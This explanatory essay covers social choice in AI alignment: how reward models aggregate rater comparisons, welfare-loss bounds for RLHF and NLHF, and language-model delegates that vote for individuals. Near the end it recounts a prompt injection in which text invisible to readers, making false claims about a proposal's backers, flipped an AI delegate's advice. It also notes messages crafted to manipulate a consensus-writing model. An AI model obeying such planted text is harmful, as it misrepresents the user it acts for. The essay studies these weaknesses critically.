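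1. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score improves the likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer a, Σ P(a over b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), where both sums run over all the other answers b.
2. The left side adds up a's actual win rates. This is its Borda score per rater.
3. The right side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its sum is larger.
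4. The two sides are equal, so the scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda rule.

For example, suppose the five courtyard households are raters, and the three answers recommend the garden, the lawn and the paving.

| Answer | Actual win rates | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 40% against garden, 100% against paving | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| Garden | 60% against lawn, 60% against paving | 1.2 | 0 |
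| Paving | 40% against garden, 0% against lawn | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer the lawn to the garden, but only 40% do. More data would not correct this, because one set of scores can't reproduce all three win rates. The theorem also determines only the order of the scores, so it doesn't support the claim in Stanford's *Aggregation* that DPO makes answers more likely in proportion to their Borda scores.

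The result depends on which pairs raters see. Without the paving, the garden would get the higher score. Stanford's chapter warns that developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial answers, and that different raters may judge different pairs. Each choice changes the implicit voting rule, and a developer could easily make it to save money or effort.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

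Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, but a few users badly need to know about it.

As an invented example, suppose 20% of raters get a utility of 1 from an answer about the grant and 0 from any other answer, while the other 80% get 0 from the grant answer and 0.1 from any other. The average utility is then 0.20 for the grant answer and 0.08 for every other answer. The table shows how often raters would pick the grant answer if each followed a Bradley-Terry model, where a higher β means less noise.

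| Noise in raters' choices | Share picking the grant answer |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 53% |
| β = 5 | 50% |
| β = 10 | 42% |
| None | 20% |

The answer that mentions the grant does better when raters are noisy, because noise affects slight preferences most. If raters are careful enough to always notice a slight preference, the majority's mild preference counts in full, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

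Even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who answer without noise. They also show that pooling does rank the answers by average utility if the hidden differences between raters vary in the same way for every answer. The grant example fails this condition because the strong feelings all concern one answer. Giving less weight to intense preferences can be useful, since the people with the most extreme views may want something dangerous.

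### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda rule at least never ranks an answer below one that everyone likes less. Reward models can lose even this property when they can't give each answer any score they like. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They test two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** If every rater prefers one answer to another, the model scores it higher.
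- **Pairwise majority consistency:** If some set of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the model produces that ranking.

Standard fitting violates both, as a numerical version of Ge and colleagues' counterexample shows. Six answers differ in detail and caution, both measured relative to answer C. Of 100 raters, 60 value an answer by its detail plus three times its caution. The other 40 care only about detail and want less of it.

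| Answer | Detail | Caution | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All 100 raters prefer C′ to C, but the fitted model scores C higher. The model's weights, about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for caution, mostly reflect the many comparisons between the A, B and C groups, where detail explains the raters' choices well. C′ has slightly less detail than C, so these weights count against it. The model also fails the second requirement, because the majority's own weights would have ranked all six answers as the majority does.

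Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both. It builds a ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights can put there and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. It never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule requires only the majority's preference in each pair of answers and whether that preference is unanimous. However, it is based on the Copeland rule, and in the Pittsburgh analysis, errors in the predicted rankings could lead rules of that kind to wrong results.

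These results are theoretical. The violation in the example is tiny, and real reward models learn their own features instead of using two fixed ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model and examines what is lost by imposing the two requirements.

### How much welfare can training lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion to measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. They analyse one prompt at a time, which leaves out errors in generalising from one prompt to another.

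If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For β = 5, this is about 2.5. The grant example shows why. At β = 5, the grant answer wins half of its comparisons, and all the other answers also tie with each other. The data look the same whichever answer the minority needs, so a method can only guess, and the grant answer is worth 2.5 times as much as any other.

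One method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. The proof that this is enough takes three steps:

1. For any two answers x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y), the win rate of x over y is at most ½ + β(L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)), where L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.
2. The NLHF mixture wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted mixture, so L × U(NLHF) − ℓ × U(best) can't be negative.
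3. The ratio U(best)/U(NLHF) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the bound above.

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | About β | At least exponential in β |

The figures are for large β. Alipour and Goyal supplied the upper limit for RLHF in the middle column, since RLHF equals the Borda rule there. Gölz and colleagues had shown only that RLHF's figure grows no faster than β².

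RLHF does much worse when the trained model must stay close to the original, as it must in practice. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B but almost never C, while nearly all the comparisons involve C. Suppose also that β = 5, that 97% of people get a utility of 0.2 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, and that the other 3% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. B then beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A. Training can't make C common, so it favours B, even though A has an average utility of 0.19 compared with 0.03 for B, and 71% of people would pick A over B. NLHF would favour A because it uses the direct comparison between A and B.

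Gölz and colleagues prove that the gap can become arbitrarily large when developers choose pairs in certain uneven ways. The practical lesson is to collect comparisons between answers that the trained model might give. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the answers compared and those the model might give, and the researchers leave open how badly RLHF can do without one. The bounds also concern average utility, which can be high even when one group fares badly.

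### Inferring group shares without labels

If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model trained with either RLHF or NLHF will always give the first answer unless constrained. Kim and colleagues want the model to give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best. Comparisons limit what those shares can be but don't determine them exactly.

In an example from their paper, 30% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The method has three steps:

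1. **Find each answer's worst win rate.** A gets 55% against B, its strongest opponent. B's worst win rate is 45% and C's is 25%.
2. **Treat it as an upper limit.** Everyone whose favourite is B picks B in every comparison. The share of such people therefore can't be larger than B's worst win rate.
3. **Divide each limit by the total.** The limits add up to 1.25, so A gets 0.55/1.25 = 44%.

| Answer | Favourite of | Upper limit | How often the model gives it | After B's supporters lie |
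|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 44% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 36% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

A gets more than its share because it is everyone else's second choice. The method can't distinguish broad second-choice support from first-choice support, so it tends to favour compromises, which some people may like.

The last column shows that if B's supporters falsely put A last, they raise B from 36% to 45%, which is their share of the raters. Under the Borda rule, the same lie would change the winner from A to B, raising B from 0% to 100%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w can never push its favourite above (w + 1)/2. This limit is loose for small groups, since it would let a 30% group reach 65%.

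The main guarantee is that every favourite gets at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits, which here is 1/1.25 = 80% of its share. A developer can calculate this percentage using only the comparisons. It can be low when there are many answers. With M answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, which is 10% for 20 answers. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the method never gives the less-liked one more often. An adjustable setting shifts the method towards the answer whose lowest win rate against any other answer is highest. This is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

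Kim and colleagues tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people:

| | RLHF | NLHF | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against a random film | 78% | 77% | 60% |
| Share received by the worst-represented group, relative to its size | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The paper describes its upper limits, which averaged 19%, as meaningfully tight. But 20 shares that add up to 100% average 5%, so the average limit was nearly four times the average share.

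They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On invented questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated raters, the worst-represented group got only 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. A further test used about 52,000 general prompts and grouped people either by expertise or by preferred style. With grouping by expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. With grouping by style, it got 50%, compared with 38% under DPO. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and classified the trained model's answers, so this test shows that the method can run on a language model but provides little evidence about human raters.

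A chatbot that is proportional in this sense varies its answers to the same question. That is reasonable for film recommendations, but a student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant would hear about it only some of the time. Proportionality can also make everyone worse off. Alipour and Goyal show that if a system picks a random person's favourite each time, which is exactly proportional, its distortion grows in proportion to the number of options.

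### What average accuracy hides

Developers often judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy across all raters. Suppose 90% of raters belong to one group and 10% to another, and the groups disagree on a fifth of all pairs. The most accurate pooled model sides with the larger group every time:

| | All raters | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| Pairs on which the groups disagree | 90% | 100% | 0% |

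The model is wrong about the smaller group's preference on every pair where the groups disagree, even though its accuracy is 98% overall and 80% for that group. Any change that helped the smaller group on these pairs would lower overall accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. Their dataset combines comparisons from raters looking for helpful answers with comparisons from raters looking for harmless ones. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

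| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on helpfulness | Prefers the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both, avoiding disputed answers | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The combined model's accuracy on helpfulness does not show that it scores the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. For the last row, the researchers trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and judged each answer by the low end of its range. This method catches helpful but harmful answers without needing a record of what each rater was looking for. It would probably also penalise the grant answer, because that answer divides raters too.

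### Datasets that identify the raters

To find out which people a model serves poorly, developers need to know which comparisons came from the same person or group. Two public datasets record this. PRISM (2024) contains feedback that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in conversations with 21 language models, linked to a survey of their backgrounds and preferences. Community Alignment (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Its creators also surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading models.

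That finding points to a problem with the questions as well as the pooling. If both answers take the same view, a rater who holds another view can't express it, much as people in the Moral Machine couldn't ask for equal treatment. Community Alignment therefore had raters choose among deliberately different answers.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested what happens to groups when everyone gets the same result. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, along with details such as each person's age, gender and coffee expertise. They generated one comparison from each person in the training data. Compared with serving a coffee at random, training on the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

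Their own method learns a single policy that can give different groups different results, even when the groups overlap. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, where 1 means the group does as well as it would with the best single policy for its members.

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| NLHF for the whole population | 1.28 |
| Coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Group-based method | 1.08 |

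The method gives each group on a list fixed in advance the same worst-case guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. It protects only those groups, and it requires knowing which of them each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. A second test, on answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", used a language model's ratings instead of people's.

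Serving each group separately also assumes that people care only about the answers they get themselves. Stanford's chapter calls preferences about other people's answers "nosy". For example, someone may not want a chatbot to give anyone instructions for building a bomb. A developer can't satisfy that preference by changing only that person's answers.

### Treating AI development as social choice

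In 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* called on developers to choose their aggregation rules deliberately, and two proposals from 2026 go further.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that people should have a say before the stage of comparing answers. Groups could also help decide whether to build a system, which data to collect, who labels the data and what the system should optimise. The public constitution written on Polis was a step in this direction, since its participants proposed rules instead of judging finished answers. Bachmann and colleagues match each stage to a known kind of voting problem, so that designers can use existing voting rules whose properties are known.

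Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which answers should be allowed, rather than which is best. People rank the answers and mark those they find acceptable. Under one of their rules, a group can block an answer if every member finds it unacceptable and ranks it low enough, and larger groups can block more. With ten answers, a quarter of the voters could block the two that they all rank lowest. This would protect a minority from the answers it finds most harmful. Neither the Borda rule nor a proportional share of favourites gives this protection. But the number of answers a group can block depends on how many are on the list. If ten of twenty answers were harmful, a quarter of the voters could block only four of them.

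One objection to both proposals is that some decisions need more than a better way to combine preferences. Bachmann and colleagues cite other researchers' view that people's values change, and that people need to discuss moral disagreements before anyone counts votes. Bachmann and colleagues accept much of this and present their framework as a complement to public deliberation. They also acknowledge that most people affected are not experts in machine learning, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent them on technical choices. The result would then depend on how well the representatives understood the people they spoke for, as with the clients of Pittsburgh's food pantries.

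Neither proposal has been used to build a real system. Bachmann and colleagues offer no specific procedure to test, while Dong and colleagues ran their rules on five existing datasets, including ones on political elections and moral dilemmas. A developer would also have to accept votes that went against its commercial interests, and no aggregation rule can ensure that it will.

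## Language models that vote for individual people

Reward models combine many people's choices to train one chatbot, but a language model can also stand in for a single person. An AI delegate is a program that votes, ranks options or argues on one person's behalf, and a digital twin is a model that imitates one person's answers. This approach is virtual democracy with a language model in place of the formulas that voted on food donations in Pittsburgh. A language model can judge a proposal written in ordinary language, so nobody has to describe the options by a fixed list of features. But it also produces a fluent answer when it has almost no information to base it on. In the heart transplant study, language models predicted people's answers less accurately than a formula with six weights.

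### From an interview to a vote

The developer first collects information about the person. A demographic profile, such as age, education and political leaning, is easiest to obtain, but a long survey, a record of past votes or an interview is more informative. Most systems include this information in the model's prompt, along with the new question and an instruction to answer as the person would. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's known answers so that it learns which choices go with which profiles.

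*Habermolt* describes a public website that covers the whole process:

1. **Interview.** An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file, which it reuses for every topic.
2. **Opinion.** At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes a short opinion in the user's name.
3. **Statements.** Any agent can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
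4. **Ranking.** Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine.
5. **Correction.** Users can edit the notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recounts the vote.

By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions, about 15 per agent. Users were absent for most of this activity, so how well the agents speak for them depends heavily on how well the notes represent them.

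### What a two-hour interview adds

In the best-known test of such models, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, explain as the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

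The current version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its results.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
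| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Every method looks good in the third column, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% without using any information about individuals. The last column is more informative because it shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes. An interview closes half the gap, and a demographic profile closes almost none of it.

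As with the kidney surveys, however, a perfect model could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. If every question had two options and everyone were equally consistent, 79.5% agreement between people's repeated answers would put the ceiling on accuracy at about 88%, so there may be more room for improvement than the table suggests.

Delegates might not need the whole interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of how people would act in five economic games with real money, and no version that relied on prompting did better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. This is worrying for delegates that would vote on budgets, where, as in these games, people have to weigh their own interests against other people's.

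### A harder test with new questions

Peng and colleagues built twins of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited those people to join 19 new studies. The 1,784 people who took part and their twins answered the same questions on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and politics, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
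|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic profile | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. The correlation shows whether the twins of people with high answers also give high answers. Two sets of twins can be equally accurate but differ in correlation. Suppose two people with the same demographic profile answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built from the profile might both answer 3, and twins built from all the data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows who gave the higher answer. A vote's result can depend on the level of the answers as well as their order, since shifting every twin's answer by one point could pass a proposal that people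 would have rejected.

The twins' answers were also closer to those the underlying model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Average errors were often low because the models stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

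Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging. Their combined twins matched the person's answer 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the model's generic answer. The newer model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232. The type of question probably matters too. General Social Survey questions cover many of the same topics as a life-story interview, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions involved situations the twins' data had not covered, as is the case for a delegate voting on an unfamiliar local proposal.

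### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested language models on actual policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 pairwise comparisons among 67 proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six early models on data from half the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from their demographic profiles. The best model was right 76.7% of the time.

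The models usually did better than a rule that assumes everyone supports the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics. For left-wing participants who chose one of Lula's proposals over one he had not made, the rule was right 71% of the time and all six models were right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. A tougher comparison would be a program that always picks the more popular proposal, since Park and colleagues' table shows how accurate such a guess can be.

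The predictions were more useful for estimating the group's preferences than those of individuals. Gudiño-Rosero scored each proposal by the share of its comparisons that it won, a measure close to the Borda rule. The answers of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained around 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75%. So a model that often misjudges individuals can still help estimate what a group wants, provided its errors roughly cancel.

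All six models predicted liberals' preferences more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, even after Gudiño-Rosero balanced the training data. They were also more accurate for people with a college education.

### When errors lean one way

Suppose 52% of voters prefer A and 48% prefer B, and each voter's delegate predicts their choice. If the delegates are right 90% of the time on both sides, A's share of the vote is

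0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.10 = 51.6%

A's lead shrinks, but A still wins. Now suppose the delegates are right for 85% of A's supporters and 95% of B's. Overall accuracy is almost the same, at 89.8%, but A's share is

0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 46.6%

B wins an election that A should have won. In a race this close, with overall accuracy near 90%, an accuracy gap of just over three percentage points between the two sides is enough to change the result.

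More voters help in the first case and do harm in the second. The table shows A's approximate chance of winning if each delegate's errors are independent:

| Voters | Equal accuracy | Less accurate for A's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 95% | about 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The Pittsburgh theorem about the Borda rule gives no protection here, because these errors lean one way.

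The measured gaps in accuracy between groups are large enough to matter, but they may not come entirely from the model. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, the combined twins' accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups, but people's own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points. If one side's supporters waver more, their own votes would also be less predictable, and that part of the gap should not be attributed to the model. A gap also changes the result only if the groups vote differently.

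The underlying model can push everyone's delegate in the same direction. For example, Peng and colleagues' twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. On *Habermolt*, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own for one discussion began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions based on an interview about the topic were more varied, but there were only 33 of them.

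Different voting rules can also produce the same winner because the delegates are similar. In a simulated referendum on transport policy, *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) used 77 agents to represent Chicago's 77 community areas, and the same policy won under all three voting methods. This might reflect a real consensus, but 77 copies of one model could easily agree more than the residents would.

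People who write proposals can also exploit the model. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist describes a delegate based on his views about how companies should be run. It correctly advised him to vote against a difficult shareholder proposal. He then added text, invisible to human readers, that made false claims about who supported the proposal, and the delegate advised him to vote in favour. This was one delegate and one proposal, and he notes that advanced models often detect such tricks. But an attack that works on one delegate may work on every delegate that uses the same model, however different their users are.

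### Limiting the damage

How much a lean matters depends on the aggregation rule. If a budget were split in proportion to votes, A's side would get 46.6% of the money with the second set of delegates, instead of 52%. That is unfair, but much less so than losing everything under majority rule. In the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pournaras also argues that fairer voting methods reduce the effect of biases in AI voting assistance.

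Organisers can also measure the lean by asking a random sample of people to cast their own votes. In the example, people in the sample would choose A about 5.4 points more often than their delegates did, and adding this difference to the delegates' total gives 52% again. With a sample of 1,000, the corrected total has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 1.6 points for an ordinary poll of the same size. This method corrects the total but not the individual votes, and it works only if the people in the sample respond.

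### Should delegates negotiate or vote?

Delegates that can write could also bargain with each other. In the courtyard example, the lawn won under the Borda rule at 200 euros per household, and the garden would have cost 2,000 euros in total. Suppose the delegates agree that the three greenery households will pay 500 euros each for the garden and the two thrifty households 250 each. With the weights from that example, the greenery households score this deal at 1.5, compared with 1 for the lawn, and the thrifty households score it at 0.25, compared with −1 for the lawn. All five households prefer the deal to the lawn, but it was not among the three offers on the ballot.

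But bargaining also rewards skill. The greenery households would be no worse off than with the lawn at any price up to 600 euros, and the thrifty households at any price up to 333. The greenery households could therefore end up paying anything from 444 to 600 euros each. A delegate that reveals its household's limit or gives in too early could cost the household more than 150 euros. In a vote, every ballot counts the same however well the delegate argues.

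Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, review evidence that language model agents have such weaknesses. Groups of agents can favour whoever speaks first, conform to each other or let the more articulate agents dominate. Forster and colleagues therefore propose that agents submit ranked lists to a voting rule and keep their underlying preferences hidden from one another. They also cite a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a voting rule tended to maximise overall benefit. Uchoa and colleagues tested only one voting rule, so the comparison doesn't show how those groups would have fared under a proportional rule.

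*Habermolt* compares ten ways to produce a group statement from the same agents' opinions in ten discussions. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer the result to a basic summary written in one step, and rated from 1 to 5 how close it came to a usable policy. The table gives both judges' figures for four of the methods.

| Method | Preferred to the basic summary | Usable as policy |
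|---|---|---|
| Basic summary by one model | 50% by definition | 1.8 and 1.4 |
| The same, with a request to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |
| One model writes options, agents rank them | 24% and 36% | 2.3 and 1.8 |
| Agents write and rank options, Schulze method | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |

Letting agents write the options worked better than having them rank a central model's options, but the agents' statements had developed over weeks, which may have given them an advantage. The statements were also vague. *Habermolt* attributes this to a trade-off, because naming a deadline or a responsible authority loses some agents' support. The evidence for this is mixed, since one judge predicted that most agents would prefer the specific summary to the basic one and the other predicted that few would. Both judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so any mistakes in these carried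 over into the scores. The agents never talked to each other directly, so it is unknown whether real negotiation would work better.

Negotiation also gives attackers more text they can use in an attack. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British deliberation experiment to study messages designed to manipulate a model that writes consensus statements. The messages' success depended on how opinions were divided and on the style of argument. Once a delegate has submitted a ranking, an attacker can no longer manipulate it this way, but can still target the text of the proposals.

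### Delegates in online organisations

Delegates have already cast binding votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups, mostly in cryptocurrency, whose members get more votes if they hold more tokens. Turnout is often below 10%. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) suggests that agents could watch for relevant proposals and vote according to their users' stated preferences, even during holidays. It also warns that users may trust an agent too much to notice when conditions have changed.

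The best-documented attempt is Event Horizon, which copies each proposal from a DAO, has its users' agents vote on the copy, and then casts all the votes it controls for the winning side. Users can tell their agent how to vote, but Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describe automated voting as the default. Casting every vote for the winning side magnifies errors. If a bias in the agents cuts support for option A from 52% to 46.6%, all the votes move from A to B.

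Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a cryptocurrency network, lent Event Horizon 7 million of its voting tokens for a year to get more small holders to vote. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a blog post, the target was 2,625 participants, but only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. After Event Horizon switched to AI agents, each proposal received 80 to 90 votes.

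In May 2025, critics asked Arbitrum's members to reconsider. Goverland, an app for following such votes, lists the options as keeping the loan, cutting it to 100,000 tokens or ending the project. One participant in the forum discussion *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* voted to end the project because members had approved a plan for human participation but never the switch to agents. According to the blog post, Arbitrum let the loan expire around September 2025. Event Horizon's users or their agents kept voting, however. Goverland records a vote in Event Horizon's pool on Arbitrum's council elections, which ran from 27 November to 3 December 2025.

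This episode shows that members may object to delegates however accurate the delegates are, but it is little evidence of whether the agents represented their users. In another DAO, Event Horizon reported 160 votes in favour of a technical upgrade and one against. The upgrade may have been popular, or the agents may have been nearly identical. Comparing the agents' votes with their users' own votes would have helped to show which explanation was right.

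Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and found that it often agreed with the outcome. But the agent didn't represent any particular person, and it was instructed to choose whatever would best help the organisation grow in the long term. It was also given data on how the voting had developed and how the token's price had moved around the time of the vote, so its agreement with the outcome is weak evidence that it could judge a new proposal.

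Interest in delegates has outlasted these early projects. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed personal agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs. NEAR, another cryptocurrency network, has planned to move gradually from AI assistants to AI delegates. In traditional finance, JPMorgan is reportedly using an AI system to help vote on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets, although the system is not a personal delegate for each client.

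### Who gains a voice, and who agreed to it

The main argument for delegates is that the realistic alternative is often no vote at all. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that most people are absent when others make decisions that affect them, and that one human representative can't convey everyone's views. Low turnout can also distort a result as much as biased delegates do. In the example above, if 9% of A's supporters and 11% of B's turn out, A gets 47% of the vote, almost the same share as with the delegates that favoured B.

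Low turnout can produce a wrong result, but people can see that turnout was low. Inaccurate delegates can produce the same wrong result while the figures suggest that nearly everyone took part, which *Habermolt* identifies as a threat to democratic legitimacy. An organisation that uses delegates should therefore publish how many people voted themselves, how many gave their delegate specific instructions, and how many did neither.

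Deliberation is harder to replace because people who discuss an issue may change their minds, as some did in the Habermas Machine experiments. A delegate can report what its user thought during an interview, but the interview doesn't show what the user would have concluded after hearing a neighbour's objection. Some users may reconsider after reading the result, and a delegate that explains both sides before asking for instructions could make them better informed. But a delegate that votes automatically gives them little reason to reconsider.

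Users need to know which decisions their delegate may make, and signing up once is weak consent to dozens of later votes on topics they never discussed. The other members of the organisation also need to agree to count these votes, which was the issue in Arbitrum. It also matters who controls the delegates. After a problem with disruptive users, Event Horizon moved all voting to agents and said that it could intervene in them directly. This may stop fake accounts, but the operator could also change how a user's vote is cast.

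Privacy conflicts with accuracy because personal details help a model predict political views. Park and colleagues, for example, asked interviewees about topics including family, health of communities and experiences of arrest. A delegate with enough information to vote well therefore holds a record from which others could infer how its user would vote on almost anything. A secret ballot protects people from pressure partly because no such record exists. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* opposes personal voting agents and proposes that people vote themselves, with cryptography to keep their votes private.

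### Correcting a delegate

*Habermolt* gives users an unusually broad right to correct the agent that represents them. Every week, the site emails each user about the recent action by their agent that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they endorsed what their agents submitted.

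When a user corrects the agent's notes, its later opinions change, but its earlier opinions on similar topics stay the same unless the user finds and edits each one. This takes more work the more active the agent has been. The site also doesn't record whether the user made a correction because the agent was wrong or because they changed their mind, though only a mistake by the agent casts doubt on its earlier votes.

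A better check would be to ask users to vote on a few randomly chosen proposals before they see how their delegate would vote. Seeing the delegate's answer first could influence theirs, as the starting positions of the Moral Machine's sliders may have done. Comparing the two sets of votes would give an error rate for each user's delegate, and pooling the results would show whether the errors tend in one direction. The check would take users only a few minutes, but those who never open the weekly email might not vote on these proposals either.
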